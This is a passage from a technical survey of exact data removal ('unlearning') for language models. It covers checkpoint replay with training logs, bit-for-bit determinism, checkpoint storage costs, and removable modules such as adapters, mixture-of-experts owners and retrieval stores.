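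Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 fine-tuned language models. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model, with 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, for each source, such as one Twitter user. They recorded how each copy's weights changed, added up the changes, and applied the total to the original model. To remove a user, the developer subtracts that user's change, which leaves the total as it would have been without them.

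Simple merging works badly with many sources because the weight changes learned from each one interfere with the others. On questions about 200 authors, a merger of 200 models did no better than the model before fine-tuning. To address this, Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, randomly assigns each weight a direction, up or down, before training, and fine-tuning may move the weight only in that direction. For each source, the developer keeps a mask, which lists the weights that moved during fine-tuning on that source. To answer questions for that source, the developer applies the merged change only to those weights. With masks, the merged model assigned a 99% probability to the correct answers about the authors.

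Earlier methods also used masks, but computed them from the merged model, so removing one source meant retraining the models for all the others to get new masks. In SIFT-Masks, each mask depends only on its own source and the random directions. In a test with 500 sources, removing them all one after another took about 1/250 of the compute needed to repeatedly fine-tune one model on the remaining data. But on programming questions from Stack Overflow, SIFT-Masks performed worse than a model fine-tuned on all the sources together, probably because training on some sources helped a lot with others.

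Each mask also needs one bit of storage per weight, so masks for 500 sources take up about 16 times as much space as the model. The system has to know which source a question belongs to before it can choose a mask, which is easy for a user's own assistant but much harder for a general chatbot.

To save space, the developer doesn't store the change each source made to the model, so removing a source means recomputing its change by fine-tuning on the unwanted data again with identical software and hardware. If the developer has already deleted a user's tweets from storage, it can't remove them from the model this way.

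Kuo and colleagues' method also covers only data used in fine-tuning. If a person's page was in the original pretraining data, there is no separate change to subtract.

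## Replaying training from a saved checkpoint

A developer who trains one large model on all its data can still avoid some retraining by saving checkpoints. To remove data, the developer finds the first update that used any of the forget set, loads the last checkpoint saved before it, and repeats the rest of training without that data. The model had not yet trained on the forget set at that checkpoint, so nothing from the forget set carries over. Slices within a shard work the same way.

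### What the developer has to record

To repeat a run, the developer needs an exact record of what happened in it. Abdullah X treats this as a logging problem, much like restoring a database after a crash. A GPU usually processes a small group of examples, called a microbatch, at a time and adds up the gradients from several microbatches before it updates the weights. For each microbatch, his program writes a 32-byte record to a log. The record contains a hash of the examples' identifiers in order, the random seed, the learning rate (which scales each step), the update number, a flag for the last microbatch before an update, the microbatch's length and a checksum. A separate file, the manifest, lists the identifiers behind each hash. Neither file contains training text, and together they took up only 4.1 MB for a run of 20,256 examples.

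Before the replay, the developer makes a copy of the dataset without the forget set, so the program can't read the deleted text by mistake. The program then follows the log from the chosen checkpoint. Wherever the log lists a deleted example, the program puts dummy text in its slot and multiplies that slot's loss by zero. If an update has no retained examples, the program skips it. The loss has to be a sum over the examples, because removing one example from an average would give the others more weight. The developer also has to use the same software versions, numerical settings and type of GPU as in the original run.

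Closing the gaps changes which examples share an update, though it would be simpler. Suppose the toy model trains on 4 and 8 together and then on 2 and 6 together, and each update moves w by a quarter of the total distance from w to the examples in it. If the 8 is removed and its slot is left empty, w goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2.5. If the 2 moves up to fill the gap, w goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.625.

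Dropping a row without moving the others can make a difference only because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would get 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 adding from left to right, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. A GPU may add in a different order when a microbatch has three rows instead of four.

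In Abdullah X's tests on Pythia 160M, none of the models compared here was trained on the forget set. Dropping 20 rows near the start of the run moved the weights about as far from the replay with dummy rows as dropping 1,013 rows at random. Tiny rounding differences had evidently grown during training, regardless of how many rows were deleted. Keeping the deleted rows' slots and filling them with dummies gives the replay one correct result, which the developer can check.

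### Three exact replays

Abdullah X tested the method on three models, each on a single GPU.

| Model | Examples removed | Original run | Replay with nothing removed | Replay without the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1,013 of 20,256 | 370 s | 320 s | 311 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 | 3,183 s | 3,192 s | 3,136 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 s | 1,720 s | 1,715 s |

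When nothing was removed, each replay reproduced the original weights and optimizer state bit for bit, which is a good test of whether the log is complete. To test deletions, he compared each replay with a separate run that used the same dummies but still had the full dataset on disk. Each pair matched exactly, including all 2,775,208,960 weights of the largest model. The runs in each pair shared most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a bug that affected both.

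All three tests continued the training of existing models, the Pythia models on Wikipedia text and Llama on questions about invented authors. The replays could not remove data from the models' original pretraining, for which Abdullah X had no log. Replay also hardly changed how Llama answered. The average probability it gave the correct answers about the deleted authors went from 16.8% to 16.7%. He had trained Llama at a very low learning rate and had not measured what it knew before that training, so it may have learned little from those questions.

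### Why scattered deletions cost almost a full run

Removing 5% of Pythia 2.8B's training data took 98.5% as long as the original run, because the deleted examples were scattered at random and the replay had to start before the first of them.

Suppose a run uses each example once, and m deletions fall at random points along it. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches: one before the first deletion, one after the last, and the rest in between. All the stretches have the same average length, 1/(m + 1) of the run, because the points are random. The replay can skip only the first stretch, so the expected share of training it has to repeat is about

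1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1).

| Deletions | Scattered over the whole run | Scattered over the last 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 203 | 99.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% | 5.0% |

These figures assume that the developer has a checkpoint from just before the first deleted example. In the 2.8B test, the formula puts the first of the 1,013 deleted examples at about the 20th position out of 20,256. Each update used 16 examples, and the first deleted one appeared at step 2, so Abdullah X had to start the replay from the beginning.

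Replaying from a checkpoint saves less work when a model trains on the same data several times. Llama went through its 4,000 examples five times, so every example appeared in the first fifth of the run, and removing even one would have meant replaying at least 80% of it. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) describes rewinding to a checkpoint as trading storage for time, and points out that the worst case is the same as retraining from scratch. When deletions are scattered through the data, the average case requires nearly as much retraining.

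The 1,000 erasure requests a year came in about 17 batches of roughly 300 pages each. If those pages are scattered through the training data, each batch requires replaying 99.7% of the run, or almost 17 full training runs a year in total. Sharding the data 1,000 ways required about 4.4 runs a year, but it greatly reduced quality.

### Putting removable data last

A developer can limit the computation needed for replays by using any data that might need to be removed only in the last 5% of training, and saving a checkpoint just before that point. Each replay then covers at most 5% of the run, however many deletions there are. If all the pages in the 17 yearly batches were in that last 5%, the replays would total at most 85% of a training run.

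This suits the publisher's archive well, because the archive is small and the developer knows in advance that the licence will end. At about 1,000 tokens each, the 40,000 articles come to 40 million tokens, a tiny part of a modern dataset. It suits personal data much less, because almost any web page might mention someone who later objects. About 80% of the training data for OPEN-1B, an open model described below, came from the web, which is far too much to fit into the last 5%. As with sharding, the developer has to find copies beforehand, because removing a single repost from the main phase could mean replaying most of the run.

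The last phase should also contain plenty of ordinary data. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training to let the model settle. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports that DeepSeek lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak for its model with 1.6 trillion parameters. If the last phase consisted only of the publisher's articles and the publisher withdrew them all, the replay would skip every update in that phase, and the resulting model would never have trained at the lower rate.

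Saving removable data for the last phase would probably have mixed effects on quality. By then the model has learned from everything else, so it can build on that training when it learns from the new articles, unlike a model trained on only one shard. But developers often reserve the last phase for their best data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with science, and removable data would leave less room for it. The main phase would also have to exclude the removable sources. A developer would need to test this approach on smaller models before relying on it.

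Late data also seems more likely to stay memorised. *Hubble* (2025) describes language models trained with test passages inserted at chosen times. Models given the passages only late in training retained them better than models given them only early. In related runs, memorisation rose while the passages kept appearing and faded once they stopped. Some of these passages appeared 256 times, so the effect on an ordinary article would be smaller. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, cites findings that memorisation jumps at the end of training, but also evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through it.

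Other evidence points the other way. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models memorised email addresses on first exposure more often near the start of training than later. Some forgotten addresses also came back after the model trained on text that overlapped with them. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the concern is exaggerated for text that appears fewer than four times. Still, what affects a publisher or a private person is what the finished model can repeat, and the model has had much more time to forget early text. *Hubble* measures this more directly, so a developer should expect removable data placed at the end of training to leak somewhat more until someone asks for its removal. That may be acceptable for licensed news, but it is a poor choice for home addresses.

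Training last on the data most likely to be removed would also make it harder to edit the finished model as a stopgap. Yu and colleagues found that unlearning was generally slowest when the forget set had come last.

### Runs that go back on themselves

The log has to describe the path that led to the final model, and large runs rarely get there without backtracking. Sometimes the loss suddenly jumps (a spike), and engineers return to a checkpoint and try again. *K2-Horizon* (2026) records this for an open model with 375 billion parameters. Its developers usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but went further back 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and got past the problem only after the developers went back another 500 steps.

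Each restart from a checkpoint abandons the updates made after it, so the log needs to show which updates are part of the final model's history. Developers may also change the data after a spike. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers met about 20 spikes while training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a training system that skips the update and randomly puts its data back into later batches. In either case, the planned data order would no longer show correctly when a document affected the model.

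If the forget set caused a loss spike, a replay that copies the developer's response from the log still reflects the deleted data, because without that data the developer would not have gone back, skipped the batch or lowered the learning rate. If an automatic rule made the decision, the replay can apply the rule again. DeepSeek's system, for instance, responds to spikes automatically with a short rollback and a temporary change in how the model routes tokens to its experts. If an engineer made the decision, nobody can know what she would have done without the forget set. The influence left by such a decision is probably minute, but a developer who promises exact removal should use automatic rules.

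Packing causes a similar difficulty. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) joined its documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. Removing a document would shift the text in every later window, so a replay has to fill the gap with the same number of dummy tokens. Giving the original tokens zero weight in the loss wouldn't be enough, because they could still affect the model's predictions for the next document in the window. DeepSeek avoids this by blocking attention between documents.

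### Thousands of GPUs

Abdullah X has not shown exact replay on more than one GPU. A frontier developer splits the work among thousands, and the split affects the order in which numbers are added. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of GPUs, from two to four, and an 8-billion-parameter model's predictions changed. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed as with the usual 16-bit numbers. Such small differences can grow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way end with meaningfully different models.

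Rounding differences don't prevent exact removal. Under the usual definition, the replayed model only has to come from the same distribution as a model trained without the forget set, and rounding differences don't depend on the forget set. A developer could replay on different GPUs, get different bits, and still have removed the data. Identical bits are useful for checking, because the developer can test the log by replaying with nothing removed, and an auditor can repeat part of the replay and compare the result. A mismatch may still have an innocent cause. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, in *OpGuard*, warn that bugs and hardware glitches can silently corrupt long training runs, and a replay wouldn't repeat a temporary glitch.

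The overhead of reproducing a run bit for bit depends mostly on how much the hardware is allowed to change. It can be small if the developer repeats the run on the same set-up. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic training at full scale "with minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. Older methods can be much slower. *DASH* (2026) reports that one common deterministic mode reduces speed by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of that loss by scheduling the work better.

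However, an erasure request may arrive years after the original run, when the developer has replaced its GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues' own method gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps, and made each step take 11.8–60.5% longer in their larger tests. Donaghy and colleagues went furthest, training a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs, so that anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. They had to restart six times, and checked each restart by comparing hashes of the repeated steps.

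Donaghy and colleagues' training software took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as standard software. Even at 5.2 times, the developer uses as much extra computing power as 4.2 standard training runs before anyone has asked for a deletion, enough to retrain from scratch four times. That makes sense for a public audit, which was their goal, but not for removal alone.

### Storing checkpoints and deleting them

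An OPEN-1B checkpoint uses 10 bytes per parameter, with 2 bytes for the weight and 4 bytes for each of its two running averages. Some developers also keep a more precise copy of each weight, which raises the total to 14 bytes.

| Model | Parameters | One checkpoint at 10 bytes | Number kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 16.1 GB | About 810 (every 100 steps) | 13 TB |
| Frontier model, evenly spaced | 1.6 trillion | 16 TB | 100 | 1,600 TB |
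| Frontier model, last 5% only | 1.6 trillion | 16 TB | 11 | 176 TB |

At the price used earlier for shards, about $23 per terabyte a month, storing 100 checkpoints of the frontier model would cost about $37,000 a month, and storing the 11 late ones would cost about $4,000. A company that can train such a model can afford either. The 100 evenly spaced checkpoints would be nearly useless if the data to be deleted were scattered throughout the run, because the replay would almost always start from the first checkpoint. The 11 late checkpoints, one at the start of the last phase and one after every 0.5% of the run from there, are worth keeping if the removable data is in that phase.

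After a replay, the developer has to delete every checkpoint that the forget set influenced, including those on abandoned branches, and replace them with new ones from the replay. The new run's log also has to replace the old one, because the next deletion request will start from the new history. The checkpoint from just before the last phase needs the most careful protection, because without it, removing even a small amount of data used late in training could require a much longer replay.

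Abdullah X did not test any of these maintenance steps. Each of his experiments served a single request, so he never ran a second removal on a model he had already replayed. He also showed only that the data was gone from the copy used for the replay, not from old checkpoints or backups. Open projects also cannot recall checkpoints that other people have downloaded. Donaghy and colleagues, for example, have published theirs at 100-step intervals.

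### Redoing the later stages

When the replay of pretraining ends, the developer has a new base model but still has to repeat all later training, because that training started from the old weights. DeepSeek, for example, trained a separate specialist from its base model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. Each specialist first learned from chosen examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate the specialists. To remove pretraining data exactly, DeepSeek would need new versions of all these models.

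The developer can reuse the chosen examples if neither the old model nor its descendants wrote them. The new model has to write its own answers for reinforcement learning, because the forget set influenced the old model's answers. On a strict reading, the developer also has to replace people's ratings of those old answers, and collecting new ratings takes people as well as computers.

Developers can't rely on later training to remove the data's influence. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which text memorised during fine-tuning often remained memorised after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer could save work by adding the old fine-tuning's weight changes to the new base model, but those changes depend partly on the old base model, so the removal would no longer be exact.

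Bit-for-bit replay is harder for reinforcement learning because developers usually run one program to write the answers and another to train on them, and the two round numbers differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make them agree, which Rhyner and colleagues list as taking 22–63% more time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab has helped make a whole reinforcement-learning run reproducible. *Reproducibility*, in the documentation for the widely used language-model-running program vLLM, gives settings for the same purpose, with an example on a model of half a billion parameters.

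The later stages can easily cost more than the replay. Suppose pretraining costs $10 million and everything after it costs $3 million. Replaying the last 5% of pretraining costs $500,000, but repeating the later stages brings the total to $3.5 million. At 17 batches a year, that is almost $60 million, with only $8.5 million for the replays. The developer could save most of this by collecting requests until the next planned release, when it would repeat the later stages anyway. The publisher's 90-day deadline might leave time for that, but the GDPR's usual one-month deadline often wouldn't.

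## Attaching removable modules to a frozen base model

A replay changes the base model, so the developer has to repeat every later stage of training as well. The developer can leave the base unchanged by training it only on the other data, freezing its weights, and using the removable data only in a separate module, such as a small set of extra weights or a searchable store of text. To remove the data, the developer detaches the module.

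### When detaching a module is exact removal

Detaching a module removes its data exactly only if the base never saw the data and nothing trained afterwards depended on the module.

Suppose the toy model trains on 4 and then 2, which leaves w at 2, and the developer freezes w there. A module, v, then trains on the 8, and the prediction is w + v. The prediction moves half the distance from 2 to 8, so v becomes 3. Deleting v returns the prediction to exactly 2. In the localisation example from the first section, w also shifted slightly, so deleting v left a trace of the 8.

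The developer then trains another module, u, on a 6. If v is off during training, the prediction moves halfway from 2 to 6, so u becomes 2. If v is on, the prediction starts at 5, so u becomes only 0.5. In that case, deleting v leaves w + u at 2.5 instead of 4. The 8 still affects the model through u, even though u was never trained on it.

Ordinary practice can easily break this condition. The web pages used to train the base may include reposts of a publisher's articles. The developer may also fine-tune the system with every module attached, or train a student model on its answers. Teaching the base to follow instructions before attaching any modules is safer, though a module may then weaken what the base has learned.

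### Adapters that switch off layer by layer

LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + XᵀY.

If W is a d × d matrix, X and Y are each r × d. When d = 4,096 and r = 16, X and Y together contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W.

A developer could use SISA but train an adapter on each shard instead of a whole model. Retraining an adapter takes much less computation, but the system still can't use that adapter until retraining finishes. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes S3T, a design that postpones the retraining.

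S3T trains one layer's adapter at a time, adding a slice of the shard at each stage. It first trains the last layer's adapter on slice 1, with the others switched off. It then freezes that adapter and trains the second-to-last layer's adapter on slices 1 and 2, and so on. An adapter from stage *i* therefore depends only on slices 1 to *i*. If someone withdraws a document from slice 3, the developer switches off the adapters from stage 3 onwards and keeps the two trained without it. This requires no retraining, and the developer needs only one checkpoint, whereas SISA needs one for each slice.

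Deleting data from slice 1 would switch off every adapter, so S3T trains several versions on different orders of the slices. With four slices, four orders are enough for each slice to come first once. The table shows which slices each version can still use.

| Training order | After a deletion from slice 1 | After another from slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | None |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | None |
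| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The system switches to the version with the most usable slices, and the developer retrains only when no shard has a usable version left.

To see how long that takes, suppose there are *m* shards of *L* slices and each request hits a random slice. With only one order, the system fails once requests have hit the first slice of every shard. While *k* of those *m* slices are untouched, it takes *mL*/*k* requests on average to hit another, so the expected total is

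mL(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

With *B* orders, each starting with a different slice, the sum continues to 1/(*mB*). Five shards of four slices would last about 46 requests with one order and 72 with four. In experiments on image classifiers, SISA with this layout and no retraining stopped working after about 40 requests. Using more than *L* orders doesn't help, since every slice already comes first in one of them. With more slices, S3T handled up to three times as many requests as SISA.

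These counts are generous, because the system is considered working even if only one shard has one usable slice. Removing a document with S3T also removes the influence of every other document in its slice, so until the developer retrains, the model differs from one trained on the full retain set. Training four orders also takes about four times as much computation as training one, and this happens before any removal request arrives.

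The layered training itself seems to do little harm. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a public set of example instructions. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it scored 51.6% with layered training and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model scored 50.5% before any fine-tuning, so there was little improvement for layered training to lose. An archive that teaches a model many new facts would be a harder test.

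### Linking shards and choosing adapters

Adapters trained separately can't learn from each other's data. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) eases this restriction for image classifiers by letting an adapter also train on other shards that the developer has linked to its own. Deleting a picture then means retraining every adapter that used it. The amount of data to revisit grows with *d*² if each shard links to *d* others at random, but only with *d* if the shards form closed groups of *d*, because all the adapters in a group use the same data. With 100 pictures per shard and closed groups of eight, one deletion means revisiting 800 pictures.

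Linking shards improved accuracy by 14% over uniform sharding for the same expected amount of retraining per deletion, with as many as 256 shards. A developer can also link every shard to data that nobody is likely to withdraw, such as synthetic or carefully vetted images, which improves accuracy and adds almost no expected retraining.

SAFE's adapters take the base model's activations as input without changing them, so the base runs only once for all the adapters. LoRA adapters change the activations, so averaging the outputs of 20 LoRA adapters takes 20 passes through the model.

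Two designs from 2024 use similar modules. LMEraser divides the private data into clusters and trains a prompt, a small learned addition to the input, for each one. Kuo and colleagues' objection to clustering also applies to LMEraser, since removing a document may change the clusters. AdapterSwap trains a LoRA adapter for each group of documents and chooses which adapters to load for each question, so it can also withhold documents from users who aren't allowed to see them.

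### What goes wrong when adapters are merged

Loading one adapter per question isn't enough if the answer draws on several sources. The simplest way to combine adapters is to average the weights of the adapted models, but this can lose much of what they learned. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) fine-tuned copies of an image model with LoRA on pets, flowers and satellite photos. Averaging the three models cut accuracy on satellite photos from 97.9% to 64.2%, and on flowers from 96.9% to 70.5%. The averaged model keeps only a third of the weight changes for each subject and adds a third of the changes meant for the other two.

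Averaging works much better when the tasks are alike. On three tests of common sense, an average of three 8-billion-parameter language models scored 80.5%, close to the 81.3% of a model trained on all three datasets together.

The developer also has to average the adapters' changes, which are the products of X and Y, rather than average X and Y separately. For example, if one tiny adapter has X = 2 and Y = 3 and another has X = 4 and Y = 1, their changes are 6 and 4, which average to 5. Averaging the X's and Y's first gives 3 × 2, or 6.

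Combining the models' predictions instead of their weights kept accuracy on satellite photos at 95.1%, but it requires running every model. Either way, the developer can remove a source exactly by leaving out its model and recalculating the combination, if the rule for combining models is fixed.

### Experts trained beside a frozen partner

A mixture-of-experts model can combine modules without averaging them, because a router chooses which experts process each token in each layer. The router normally trains on all the data, so every part of it depends on every source. *FlexOlmo* avoids this by training each expert and its part of the router alongside the same frozen public model.

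The public model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that the experts will replace, and places the copies beside the originals. The owner then trains only the copies, on 50 billion tokens of its own data, and keeps everything from the public model frozen. The trained copies form a new expert that learns to work with the public one and so, indirectly, with other owners' experts. When the researchers trained the experts without the frozen public expert, the merged model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and its mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

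The router has one row of numbers for each expert. It multiplies each row by the token's internal representation to get a score, then turns the highest scores into shares. The row for an owner's expert starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and trains with the expert while the public row stays frozen. To remove the owner's data, the developer deletes both the expert and its row. Suppose a token scores 2 for the public expert, 3 for news and 1 for mathematics, which gives them shares of 24%, 67% and 9%. After the developer deletes the news expert and its row, the public and mathematics experts get 73% and 27%, the same shares they would have if the news expert had never existed.

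The next table gives results for a version with four sources: public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate experts | 46.7 |
| Separate experts, with the router tuned after merging | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, all the data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

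Separate experts perform about as well as a jointly trained model at equal computation, but joint training on all the data, with twice the computation, scores 3.7 to 4.8 points higher. Frontier developers will often care more about the second comparison, since good data is scarce.

The full version has eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for each token. Each added expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, so a model with one expert for each of 100 owners would have over 430 billion parameters. The computation per token would hardly grow, because only four experts run for each token.

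Dropping the news expert from the full version lowered its score for writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. This wasn't a very demanding test, because the public model alone already scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full version. The test also depended on how well a classifier had removed news from a web crawl, because the public expert would still have been trained on any article the classifier missed.

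Switching an expert off doesn't delete its file. With the mathematics expert in place, the researchers got the combined model to reproduce 0.7% of 10,000 mathematics documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on those documents. An owner who withdraws its data would therefore want the developer to erase every copy of the expert, including those in old releases.

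### Traces left in the router

Tuning the router after merging is optional and raised the average score by about one point in both versions. The tuning uses only public text, but it still breaks the condition for exact removal. Each owner trains a classifier on its private data and uses it to pick the public documents that most resemble that data. The tuning then adjusts all the rows together while all the experts are running, just as u was trained with v switched on. If the developer later deletes the news expert and its row, the other rows still reflect both the news data and the deleted expert.

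The trace is probably small, because eight rows in each of 32 layers come to about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters. A developer that keeps the untuned rows can also avoid it easily. After a deletion, the developer can restore those rows immediately, losing about a point of performance, and then repeat the tuning without the deleted source. The original tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what one expert trained on. Strictly, *FlexOlmo*'s guarantee of complete removal holds only for the untuned model or for one retuned without the deleted source.

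A router row can also reveal something about the data while the expert is in use. Jiang and colleagues point out that *FlexOlmo* computes its rows as averages over private data alone. This somewhat overstates the problem, since further training changes each row after that. Their own design mixes in *m* public documents. If the owner has *N* private ones, the starting row is

N/(N + m) × private average + m/(N + m) × public average.

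They argue that nobody can recover the private average without knowing *N*. That seems too optimistic. They used 500 public samples, and if the publisher added that many public samples to its 40,000 articles, the private average would still make up 98.8% of the row. Anyone who roughly guessed the size of the archive could get very close to the private average. An average over 40,000 articles reveals little about any single article, but it may well reveal what kind of archive it is.

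Removing data from MetaMoE is harder because its last step tunes the router and all the experts together on public text, which makes every expert depend on the others. For exact removal, a developer would have to repeat that step after each deletion, starting from saved copies of the separate experts. MetaMoE averaged 81.6% on the common-sense tests, against 77.5% for *FlexOlmo*'s method, and some of that gain may come from the joint step. Each expert also trains on public documents that its owner chose, but this doesn't complicate removal because no expert uses another owner's choices.

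### Keeping the text outside the weights

A developer can avoid training on removable text by putting it in a store that the model searches when it answers. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and permissively licensed code, and kept news, books and emails in separate stores. Deleting a document from the store guarantees that it won't contribute to any later answer, and requires no retraining.

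They compared two ways of using the store. One finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt. The other saves an entry for every token in the store, with a list of 2,048 numbers describing the text before it. When the model is about to write a token, the system finds the entries whose preceding text is most similar and sees which tokens came next. It then mixes these with the model's own prediction:

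λ × model's probability + (1 − λ) × store's probability.

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Across eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike the training data, the model alone averaged 19.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier data, averaged 11.3. Adding passages to the prompt lowered the first model's average to 16.9, while using the token-by-token method instead lowered it to 12.0, which closes 91% of the gap with Pythia.

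With its store, the model predicted news better than Pythia did, but it closed only 28% of the gap with Pythia on books. Each store held the same kind of text as the test, which made the search easier than it would be for a general chatbot. Putting passages in the prompt gave weak results, but these are probably out of date because current models are much better at using such passages.

At two bytes per number, the token-by-token method needs about 4 terabytes for a billion entries before compression. The publisher's archive of 40 million tokens would need about 160 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the text itself. The system also has to search the store for every token it writes. Passages take far less space, but they make every prompt longer.

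SILO meets the condition for exact removal if the base model's training data contains no copies of the stored text. However, openly licensed text can contain personal data. Min and colleagues didn't filter personal information out of the training data, so an erasure request could still apply to the weights.

### Stores built from the training data

Some designs train the model on the same text that they put in the store, but try to keep the details out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual facts. A helper model marks each fact in the training text as a lookup, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. The loss excludes the returned value, so the model learns to look up the date without having to memorise it. The facts go into a database with 54.6 million entries,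 which the finished model queries when it needs one.

This method improved factual accuracy. In biographies written by the largest model, which has 382 million parameters, 31.9% of the facts were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for a Llama 2 model about 18 times as large. However, marking the facts takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, one pass over the text by the 8-billion-parameter helper takes nearly as much computation as training the 382-million-parameter model on it eight times. Marking would add proportionally less computation when training a larger model.

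The deletion test used questions about invented authors. After the entries for 5% of the data were deleted, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never trained on that data, and its other abilities didn't suffer. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a successor, reports similar results.

But the model had absorbed some facts anyway. On a test of facts from Wikipedia, it scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of the 38.5% may be good guesses, such as a person's native language from their name. But the model can also learn facts during training. The loss ignores each marked value, but the model still reads it and learns to predict the words that follow. It also learns normally from any fact that the helper missed. Deleting an entry therefore removes the stored fact, but not whatever the weights have learned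 from the text.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, found far less in the weights of the same 382-million-parameter model. They ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted a fact and then asked for it. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. This may be compatible with the 38.5% figure, because the questions were different and the model's lookup returned "unknown", which may have discouraged it from answering from memory.

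With lookups working, 0.7% of deleted answers survived in the original database, and 13.6% in small databases designed to make deletion difficult. For example, after the auditors deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the lookup found another entry listing Washington, D.C., as the seat of its government. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how complete a deletion is depends mainly on whoever manages the database. Their settings probably made the problem worse, because the lookup returned the nearest entry even when it fell below the usual similarity threshold. Returning "unknown" in those cases might prevent many of these answers, but the developer would still have to look for reworded versions of deleted entries, as it does with reposted articles.

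*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. Its design, MUNKEY, gives every training picture an entry with a fixed key that describes the picture and a learned token that holds details specific to it. To classify a new picture, the system finds the most similar keys and feeds their tokens to the classifier along with the picture. During training, it randomly hides either the picture or the token so the classifier can't rely entirely on either one.

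Deleting an entry takes almost no time, and training took only 2–5% longer per pass through the data than for an ordinary classifier. However, the shared classifier trained on all the pictures, and Laguna and colleagues say the design encourages the separation but does not formally guarantee it. They checked the separation with membership tests, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. With the store disconnected, the attacker did little better than chance.

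After 2% of a set of skin images was deleted, the system classified 85.5% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 81.4% for a retrained version. The gap may reflect a small trace of the deleted images, but it was within the variation between runs. This result is good evidence for approximate unlearning, but not for exact removal.

### Choosing the size of a module

The designs differ most in how much data each module holds. The table compares them on this and on how much they add to a model's cost.

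| Design | Guarantee if the condition holds | Smallest part removable at once | Added cost | Largest test described here | Loss compared with joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3T | Isolation | A slice | One training run per slice order; one pass per shard | 5 shards of 64 slices | Small for layered training; sharding adds more |
| SAFE | Isolation | A shard, if no other adapter used it | Small adapters; one pass through the base | 256 shards | Smaller than with unlinked shards |
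| FlexOlmo | Isolation, without router tuning | One owner's data | 50 billion training tokens per owner; about three times the computation per answer | 7 owners and a public expert | 3.7–4.8 points |
| SILO | Isolation | A document | A search for every token; terabytes of storage | A billion tokens per store | 9% of the original gap |
| Limited memory models | Localisation | A fact | Marking all the text; a lookup for each fact | 54.6 million facts | None found; facts improved |
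| MUNKEY | Localisation | A picture | 2–5% more training time; several passes per picture | About 107,000 pictures | None found |

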